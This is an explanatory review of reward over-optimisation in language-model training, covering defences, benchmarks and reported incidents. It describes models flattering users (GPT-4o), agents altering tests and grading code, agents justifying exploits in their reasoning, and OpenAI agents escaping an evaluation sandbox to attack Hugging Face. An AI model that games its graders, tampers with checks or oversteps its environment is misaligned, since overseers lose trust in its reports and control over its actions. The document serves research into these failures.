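A developer cannot detect an error that every member shares from the ensemble's scores alone, however they are used. If every member scores a response one point too high, the scores are the same as if the response were one point better and no member had overrated it. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by adding any function to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error, which leaves the scores unchanged. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs information from outside the ensemble.

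Audits often use a stronger judge's verdict in place of true quality. But the judge also makes mistakes, and if these are independent of the members' errors, each one looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. If the members' true shared variance is 0.2 and the judge's error has a variance of 0.5, the audit will give a shared variance of 0.7. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by measuring the members' errors against two outside judges and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements, in which the judges' errors cancel on average. The correction requires the two judges to make independent mistakes, which is plausible if one is a program that checks answers and the other is a language model, but much less so if they are two related language models.

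### Disagreement on ordinary and adversarial responses

Disagreement could still help catch responses that only some members score too highly. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with the gold reward model and the two proxies from their simulation. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 among responses from their adversarial policy. Disagreement therefore accounted for about half of the variation in the gold score among adversarial responses, compared with about 0.25% among ordinary ones.

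A penalty on disagreement would therefore mostly add noise while the policy writes ordinary responses, and would start to help once it writes very strange ones. These figures suggest penalising disagreement only above a high threshold. Bukharin and colleagues used such a threshold to select training data, keeping an adversarial response only if its disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

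The figure of −0.70 probably overstates how useful disagreement is as a warning sign. The adversarial policy had learned to write responses that one reward model scored highly and the other scored low, so the test contained few responses that both wrongly scored highly. The paper also uses one symbol for both plain disagreement and the attack's objective, r₁ − λr₂, and does not make clear which one it compared with the gold score. If it was the objective, the correlation partly reflects the second reward model correctly giving these responses low scores.

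A 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, cited by Afrin and Shihab, supports the weak result for ordinary responses. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to decide which comparisons people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Pretraining on vast amounts of text shapes a reward model's hidden states h, but the weights w that turn them into a score come only from the preference data, so the team treats the weights as the main source of error. Their measure of uncertainty is

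$$U=b\,\sqrt{h^{\top}M^{-1}h},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i h_i h_i^{\top}$$

The sum covers every chosen and rejected response in the training data, λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b sets the overall scale. The measure is large when a response's hidden state points in a direction that few training responses share. Suppose hidden states have only two entries and λ is 1. If 99 training responses have the hidden state (1, 0) and three have (0, 1), M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. A new response then has an uncertainty of 0.1b if its hidden state is (1, 0) and 0.5b if it is (0, 1). The developer inverts M once, so the measure adds little computation to policy training.

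Their training method, AdvPO, does not penalise responses one by one. It assumes that the true weights lie somewhere in a region around the estimated ones, and trains the policy to do well under the worst weights in that region. Let g be the average hidden state of the policy's responses minus the average for a set of acceptable reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Apart from the usual KL penalty, the objective then becomes

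$$w^{\top}g-b\,\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}$$

This penalty is never larger than the average of per-response penalties for the same difference g, and it can be much smaller. In the example above, suppose that half of the policy's responses have the hidden state (0, 1), half have (0, −1), and the reference responses average zero. A per-response penalty would subtract 0.5b from every score, but AdvPO subtracts nothing, because any error in the weights that overrates one half underrates the other by the same amount. If training then shifts the policy towards the overrated half, g and the penalty are no longer zero.

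Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested AdvPO on Anthropic's preference data and on summaries of Reddit posts. They report that it reduced over-optimisation and, in evaluations that involved people, produced better policies than standard PPO and than earlier uncertainty penalties. In a simulation where the true reward was known, their uncertainty measure also tracked the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward.

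This is consistent with the correlation of −0.05, because an uncertainty measure can rise on average as a policy drifts from the training data and still be useless for ranking two ordinary responses. AdvPO uses the average, and the evidence for uncertainty measures is better at that level.

The method misses some errors. If annotators consistently preferred longer answers, the data contain plenty of long answers, so the measure gives them low uncertainty even though their scores may be wrong. The matrix M also counts single responses, whereas preference labels constrain only the difference in score between two responses. If both answers in every training pair contain a bulleted list, M treats lists as familiar, but the labels don't show how much a list should affect the score. The theory behind the measure assumes an infinitely wide network, so its guarantee is only a rough guide for real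 reward models.

### Stopping early and penalising divergence

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to stop training sooner. In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that "you can't even run RLHF for too long" because the policy soon learns to game the reward model (quoted in Willison, 2024).

A developer does not have to find the exact peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues, a policy at t times the distance of the peak has a fraction

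$$t\,(1-\log t)$$

of the maximum gain. Since distance here is the square root of the KL divergence, stopping at half the ideal KL divergence keeps 95% of the gain, and stopping at twice the ideal keeps 92%. These figures describe averages, and some prompts may be far past their own peak when the average is at its best.

Even a rough estimate requires some measure of quality other than the proxy reward, which keeps rising even as quality falls. Human evaluation is the obvious choice, but Bukharin and colleagues warn that it is expensive and easily misses small declines. A simple calculation supports them. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from an even 50% at two standard errors takes about 2,500 comparisons, and a developer would need that many at every checkpoint. A rate of 55% takes only 400, so a collapse is much less expensive to detect than the start of a decline. A measure of average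 uncertainty like that of Zhang, Ton and colleagues might provide a cheaper warning.

Developers also cannot use a smaller model to decide when to stop training a larger one. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked in less than half as many steps as the 4-billion-parameter one, so stopping at the smaller policy's peak would have been far too late for the larger.

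A stronger KL penalty is the usual alternative, but in the simulations of Gao and colleagues it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. One reason it gives limited protection is that KL divergence can stay small even when rare events become common. If one response in 10,000 is bad and training raises that share to 10%, the KL divergence is 0.60 nats, slightly less than the 0.64 nats for best-of-4 sampling. The coverage coefficient from the section on theory, which averages how many times more likely the policy's responses have become, is 101 for the policy with 10% bad responses and only 2.3 for best-of-4. A penalty based on this coefficient would therefore discourage the first policy far more strongly.

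### Softened best-of-n

A softened version of best-of-n favours high scores without always taking the top one. Jain and colleagues do this with Gumbel noise. Their main aim was to hide which individual preferences went into the reward model, but the noise also limits over-optimisation. Other researchers had already studied the same algorithm under the name SoftBoN.

In the example from the section on theory, one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score. Under ordinary best-of-n, the mean true reward falls from 0.98 with 100 samples to 0.37 with 10,000. With Gumbel noise of scale 0.02, the share of worthless responses among those selected levels off at 0.5% however many samples the developer draws, and the mean true reward approaches 0.975. The developer loses very little true reward and no longer has to know the right number of samples.

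Developers do have to know how much noise to add, however. At a noise scale of 0.001, the share of worthless responses would level off at 9%, and the mean true reward would be 0.91. Jain and colleagues derive the best scale for normally distributed errors as ε/√C, where ε is the reward model's error and C is the coverage coefficient of the policy the developer hopes to match. For ε = 0.35 and C = 2, this gives about 0.25. Developers usually don't know C, so they can't calculate the exact scale, but the formula still shows how the noise should change with the quality of the reward model.

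A stricter kind of softening replaces the exponential weights of the KL-penalised optimum with linear ones. Huang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as inference-time pessimism, and it achieves the lowest regret that their theory allows. The method draws responses from the starting policy and accepts each one with a probability proportional to

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

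Here λ is a cut-off, chosen so that this weight averages 1 over the starting policy's responses. In the earlier example, rare bad responses scored 10β above the rest, and exponential weights raised their share of the output to 69%. The linear rule makes them only about 11 times as likely as under the starting policy, which gives them a share of 0.11%. It limits rare excellent responses with the same score just as much.

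Jain and colleagues compared ordinary best-of-n, Gumbel noise and a private version of the linear rule on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using four reward models and two language models. Ordinary best-of-n got worse beyond a certain number of samples, but neither softened method did. At equal levels of privacy, the linear rule did as well as Gumbel noise or better. All of these tasks have checkable answers, so the results are little evidence of how the methods would perform on essays or advice. The guarantee for Gumbel noise can also take many samples to become useful. They estimate that it takes about 10,000 if rewards range up to 5 and the noise has a scale of 1.

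### Whether a reward model has to be robust everywhere

All of these defences leave the reward model fixed. A developer can instead keep asking people to judge the policy's newest responses and retrain the reward model on those judgements. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem this solves.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave, of FAR.AI, argues that many plans for making AI safe rely on helper systems to train or check a main system, and that these plans fail if the main system can exploit the helpers. He considers the risk high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because the training objective directly rewards exploitation, and low to medium for imitation learning, where the system only copies examples. He does not expect greater capability to solve the problem. His evidence includes an attack on KataGo, a Go program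 that plays better than any human, in which an adversary trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo won 97% of its games against it.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. If a policy learns to exploit the reward model, he argued, people will label the resulting responses in the next batch, and those labels will correct the reward model. The reward model will still have errors elsewhere, but it only has to be accurate on responses that the current policy might produce. Each batch of labels makes a bit more optimisation safe. On this view, a less robust reward model just needs more labels, and Greenblatt expected the need for extra labels to shrink as models grew and companies improved their methods. He added that a policy that exploits its reward model is normally less useful, which gives companies a strong reason to fix the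 problem early.

Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF. He wrote that, at worst, the policy would jump from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. He was less confident about the number of labels needed, which might grow exponentially instead of linearly with the difficulty of the task. Suppose 20 features of a response can each be present or absent, and every combination is a possible exploit. Twenty corrections might be enough if they generalise from one combination to others, but if every combination needs its own correction, people would have to make over a million and might as well score the policy's responses directly.

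He also worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could have a lasting effect. Part of the policy might learn to fool the training process, and later corrections might make that part harder to detect instead of removing it. Greenblatt thought that a temporary incentive to exploit the reward model would have little effect on the policy's general behaviour.

Greenblatt and Gleave also discussed DPO, which had just appeared. Greenblatt suggested that anyone with Gleave's concerns should expect DPO to resolve them, since it has no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that DPO only made the problem implicit, and proposed testing it with the methods of Gao and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues did so a year later and found the same rise and fall, as Gleave had expected.

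### Repeated relabelling in experiments

Whether training finds an error in a reward model depends on how close the error lies to the policy's current behaviour, as Greenblatt's argument implies. Existing experiments do not support the stronger claim that training finds every error. The over-optimised policy of Bukharin and colleagues rarely made the serious errors that their adversarial policy found every time, and a normal policy is unlikely to reach the gibberish that outscores GPT-5's answers. But the policy of Zhao and colleagues quickly learned to write an empty heading that its judge accepted, despite a KL penalty.

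His argument also implies that fresh labels should let a policy train further without harm. Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment partly confirms this. By the last round, policies could go past the point where gold scores had collapsed in the first round, although some over-optimisation remained.

This worked only if every round restarted from the original policy. Policies that continued from the previous round never recovered, even though their reward model had new labels. This supports Gleave's concern about lasting effects, at least in the weak sense that correcting the reward model does not automatically correct the policy. In the same discussion, he had proposed a very similar remedy. After each round of labels, the developer would return the policy to its last checkpoint and retrain it with the new reward model, so that the final policy would never have been rewarded for the exploit.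 He expected this to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF.

The advantage of pooling labels from all rounds is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's argument. If a reward model needed to be accurate only on the current policy's responses, the newest labels should have been the most useful. Old labels may help because a policy can return to an exploit that the reward model no longer penalises, or because more data make a better reward model.

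The experiment is a harsh test of Greenblatt's position because each round lasted 6,000 steps, long enough for a policy to change completely. He assumed that people would provide labels often enough to catch an exploit before it took over. The models were also tiny. A fairer test would hold the total number of labels fixed and vary how often the reward model received them.

The adversarial training used by Bukharin and colleagues is another form of repeated relabelling, with labels supplied automatically. It stopped their attack with relatively few new pairs, which suggests that corrections generalise and that the number required need not be exponential. However, experiments by Tamber and colleagues showed that a reward model resistant to one kind of attack may still fail against others.

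Labelling fresh responses helps only if the new labels are correct. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the same unchanged judge compared the policy's newest stories throughout training, and some policies still peaked and then declined. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the new labels came from the gold reward model, so they were correct by definition.

More labels cannot correct a mistake that most annotators make. If 55% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, further labels only train the reward model more reliably to score the wrong answer 0.2 points higher. Greenblatt explicitly assumes that the policy cannot fool the people who label its responses. Gleave thought this assumption would fail on tasks too complex for people to judge without help from other AI systems, which a policy could exploit in turn.

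## Reports from real training runs and deployed models

Most of what outsiders know about reward failures in commercial training comes from developers' own accounts, and only some of these failures involve a learned reward model. An AI agent that tampers with a test or a grading program exploits a proxy, but this is not evidence that a learned classifier failed. GPT-4o's flattery, the best-known failure in a released product, probably did involve a learned reward model, and it began with users rewarding flattering responses.

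### Flattery in GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

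In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

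A small change in weights is enough to produce such an effect. Suppose that a flattering remark costs a response 1 point on the primary signal and earns it 2 points on user feedback, and that user feedback makes up a share w of the total reward. The remark then changes the reward by

$$2w-(1-w)=3w-1$$

so flattery pays once w exceeds one third. In the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.1, raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 multiplies the odds of the flattering version by e³, or about 20. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these numbers only illustrate how abruptly the balance can tip.

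OpenAI refers only to "reward signals", but the update almost certainly used a reward model. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the policy has just written and no user has rated, so something has to predict whether a user would have clicked thumbs-up. Even a perfect predictor would have rewarded flattery if users give flattering responses a thumbs-up. The episode is therefore better evidence of a badly chosen target than of classifier errors.

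*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought the GPT-4o update was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up data, and who called any use of such data risky. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so perhaps only the separate reward was new.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

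Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared datasets. None of the tests OpenAI used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered their impressions but released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

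The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. Simulations with a gold reward model have the same weakness when the gold model shares the proxy's errors. The expert testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval or a prepared dataset, but they were the hardest to quantify.

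OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase that users could join to give direct feedback.

### Goblins and the "Nerdy" personality

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* summarises the company's findings. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training for "Nerdy", a personality setting in ChatGPT, where a reward signal meant to identify good answers happened to favour creature metaphors.

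Responses in ChatGPT's Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The remaining third came from outside the Nerdy personality, because a feedback loop during training had spread the habit beyond the personality that the reward was for.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Similarly, in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, a corrected reward model could not fix a policy that had already over-optimised an earlier one.

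OpenAI again mentions only a reward signal. It is unlikely that anyone wrote a rule rewarding mentions of goblins, so the signal probably came from a learned scorer or a language model acting as judge. If so, this is a clearer example of a shortcut than the GPT-4o case, since there is no sign that users wanted goblins. The problem was also unusually easy to trace because it showed up as a specific word, which is easy to count. Flattery and overconfidence can't be detected by counting a single word, so a developer could train them into a model in the same way without noticing.

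### DeepSeek-R1 and the 400-step limit

The Chinese company DeepSeek limited its use of learned rewards in advance. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, only on problems with checkable answers. The reward gave equal weight to correctness, meaning a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and to use of the required format.

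DeepSeek used no learned reward model to score either whole answers or single steps on reasoning problems, because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated training.

Rules could not score responses to general requests, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for the second model, R1. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek language model, rather than human annotators, judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses comparable across the dataset. Randomising the order and balancing the lengths address two of the biases described earlier. The other reward model learned to classify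 responses as safe or unsafe from 106,000 labelled examples.

The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the policy's reasoning. The safety model scored the reasoning as well.

The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400. It found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. As evidence, it published a curve from a training run in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls.

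Leading developers rarely publish such a curve, but this one is not a clean example of over-optimisation as defined here. The helpfulness model was trained on non-reasoning questions, so the curve shows the policy losing programming skill, which the reward never measured. Its answers to general questions may still have been improving. DeepSeek reports no matching run without the reward model, so it is unclear whether the same amount of training on general requests would harm programming anyway.

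The step limit was probably a stronger safeguard than the KL penalty. DeepSeek reports using a KL coefficient of 0.001 in the first stage and keeping most of that stage's settings for the second. In the first stage, it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved within each 400-step block but not over the whole run.

The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives test results from before and after the final stage.

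| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, win rate) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Programming performance did not fall within the 400-step limit. The figures combine the last 400 steps with the 1,300 before them, but most of the gain on general requests probably came from the last 400, because an earlier stage of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning had raised AlpacaEval only from 50.1 to 55.8 and lowered Arena-Hard from 77.0 to 73.2.

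Language models judge both of those tests, so the gains do not prove that people would prefer the new answers. Arena-Hard is especially weak evidence because DeepSeek had used the Arena-Hard prompt format to label the pairs for the helpfulness model. The test's judge was a version of GPT-4, not DeepSeek's own model, but both were given similar instructions.

### Which rewards developers use now

DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeek-V4*, replacing scalar reward models with rubric judges. The other 2026 reports described in the first section show a broadly similar shift.

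The change does not remove the problem that made DeepSeek cautious. DeepSeek warned in its account of R1 that any reward assigned by a model instead of predefined rules becomes easier to exploit as training progresses, and a rubric judge is such a model. DeepSeek had also used a language model to compare answers with reference solutions when it selected some of R1's training examples. Zhao and colleagues' judges accepted empty headings in the same task. Selecting examples once, however, gives a policy less opportunity to learn a judge's mistakes than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning do.

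OpenAI discloses much less. Its 2025 account lists what it wants its reward signals to capture, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The account does not specify how OpenAI weights these, which of them it measures with learned models, or what data it trained those models on. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number of training pairs, the labelling procedure and the training settings, so other researchers can at least judge where its reward models might fail.

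The published failures are also a biased sample. GPT-4o's flattery reached millions of people before OpenAI explained it, and the goblins were easy to notice. A developer that catches a fault before release has little reason to write about it, and nobody can report a fault that hasn't been noticed. The number of known cases is therefore very weak evidence of how often learned rewards go wrong.

The causes are also uncertain, because developers rarely publish a control run, a second training run that differs only in the suspected reward. OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-4o describe no version trained without the thumbs-up signal. That comparison would have been especially useful because OpenAI blames a combination of changes.

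### Agents that exploit tests and graders

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor, can often access the program that scores them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes models that altered tests or scoring code to get better results. This can happen without any learned reward model failing, because the agent changes how it is scored.

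The number of cases found depends on the search method. For OpenAI's o3 model, METR first inspected runs with abnormally high scores on a set of research engineering tasks. In three groups of tasks where this turned up cheating, it then read every run and found far more attempts. Many had failed, so counting only successful cheats would have missed most of the attempts. On another set of tasks, many scores were only pass or fail and a successful cheat looked the same as an honest pass, so METR had a second model flag suspicious runs. Checking high scores and using a second model both raised many false alarms.

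Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with built-in shortcuts, which let an agent skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby metadata or tamper with the functions that evaluate its work. In 72% of the episodes with reward hacking, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the exploit. A policy that had merely drifted towards a style the reward model scores highly would not produce such reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the 72% figure and adds that agents sometimes cheat despite instructions not to, even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

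In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* that the agents were looking for answers to the evaluation.

Nothing in this account suggests that a learned reward model was involved. An evaluation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the agents were probably not being trained on the score they pursued. Their tendency to pursue it presumably came from earlier training. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that many of the automatically graded tasks used to train such agents were faulty or impossible, so they mainly taught the agents to cheat.

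### Anthropic's model trained in flawed environments

Anthropic tested this suspicion in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, in the worst training environments they could find. The model chose to hack in a replica of the conditions that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary Opus model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

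IT之家 summarises the August study differently, saying that models which learn to cheat in training go on to develop more serious misalignment. The two descriptions are compatible if the serious behaviour appeared mainly when the model had signs that it was being graded. They still suggest different risks, because a model that misbehaves only when graded may be fairly safe in ordinary conversation but not in an automated task with a visible score.

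This study includes a comparison with ordinary Opus, while the GPT-4o and goblin reports have no similar comparison. However, Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, which limits what the study shows about normal products. The training described in Astral Codex Ten used automatic grading, so the study concerns faulty tests rather than faulty reward models.

According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has proposed that the two kinds of failure look so different because an agent can hack an automated grader outright but can only flatter or otherwise game one that applies a loose rubric. This explanation fits the contrast between the attack on Hugging Face and GPT-4o's flattery. But it overstates how robust learned judges are, since the bare headings in Zhao and colleagues' experiment earned full marks without any flattery.

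### Cheating rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of current models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the models' rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, followed by three more OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest rates, 62.8% and 50.9%.

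With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's. The gap between Grok and Gemini equals three scenarios. A few scenarios could not explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, although a different selection might change its size.

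A model that rarely cheats may not be robust in other ways. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that results vary greatly with the type of test. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best against prompt injection, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5%.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, which also makes some of the models compared. The tracker's rates measure how often finished models cheat when a test allows it. They cannot show whether a model learned to cheat from a reward model, a faulty unit test or something else, and a developer could lower its rate by repairing its coding environments without changing its reward models.

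## What benchmarks, audits and guarantees can establish

A finished model's cheating rate comes too late for a developer who is about to start training. That developer needs a prediction about a policy that doesn't exist yet. Written out in full, the prediction would be

$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_K}\big[q(x,y)\big]\ge q_0\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here π_K is the policy produced by optimising a named starting policy against a named reward model up to a budget of K. D is the set of prompts, q is true quality on a stated scale, q₀ is the lowest acceptable average quality, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For example, the claim might be "with 95% confidence, 10 nats of reinforcement learning will leave the average human rating above 7 out of 10". The claim must include the budget because almost no reward model is safe under unlimited optimisation. Rare disasters can still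 occur when the average is acceptable, so a safety claim would need a separate limit on the share of bad responses.

### How RewardBench 2 scores a reward model

The original *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model ranks a chosen response above a rejected one, so guessing earns 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one correct response and three incorrect ones. The reward model gets credit only if the correct response scores highest, so guessing earns 25%. The table lists the six domains and the scores of the top model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama.

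| Domain | Prompts | How the team established which response is correct | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on its accuracy | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding one letter | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and human annotation | 96.7 |
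| Focus | 495 | The incorrect responses answer altered versions of the prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check; several answers are correct | 81.2 |

The Ties domain has questions like "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model's result depends partly on whether it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 2.0, the gap is 0.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the model passes both parts. If "red" scored 5.0, the model would still pass the first part but fail the second, and a policy would gain more reward from switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

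About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished questions from real users, and the prompts were checked to ensure that none overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. This matters because developers may have trained their reward models on prompts from public tests. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, though some of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct response above three incorrect ones. A model that does so for each incorrect response 93% of the time, independently, does so for all three only 80% of the time.

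The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts. At these sample sizes, the top model's average of 84.1 has a sampling error of about ±2 points. The models ranked eighth to fifteenth all score between 75.3 and 76.7, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

The factuality labels may also contain errors that both labelling models share. Gehrmann had language models judge whether an article supported a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. None of the models matched the human labels more than 74% of the time. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but agreement between two language models does not establish that a label is right.

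### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. They used each of 113 reward models to select among the responses, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among a few strong ones. Best-of-16 also corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the original model.

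Benchmark accuracy predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy was trained with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Low-scoring reward models produced somewhat worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

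Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did not help the policy at all. Their backbones came from a different but related lineage. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained the Tulu 3 8B policy poorly, even though both derive from the same pretrained Llama model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

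This advice complicates the choice of models for an ensemble. Models with different backbones are less likely to share errors, but one from a different lineage than the policy may provide a poor training signal.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, as reward models improved, the top models' scores on the original RewardBench came to correlate negatively with the quality of the policies trained on them. That paper introduces a competing benchmark, but Malik and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original RewardBench, also found reason for concern. Scores on the original and on their newer benchmark agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which may mean that some developers had fitted their models to the original.

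A benchmark must also assume a view of what counts as a good response. Gehrmann argues that reward models encode their developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse, and doubts that general benchmarks can compare them. The ranking of models can also change when they are used for a narrow task. On difficult translation pairs, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022 picked the better Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For translations from Chinese into English, the metric was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%.

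### Accurate scores that teach slowly

One reason for the weak link with reinforcement learning is that accuracy counts only the order of the scores. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which finds that the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses also affects training. The gradient of the average score shows why. For a single prompt, with r̄ as the average score,

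$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}$$

If all of the policy's responses get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if the scores rank the responses perfectly.

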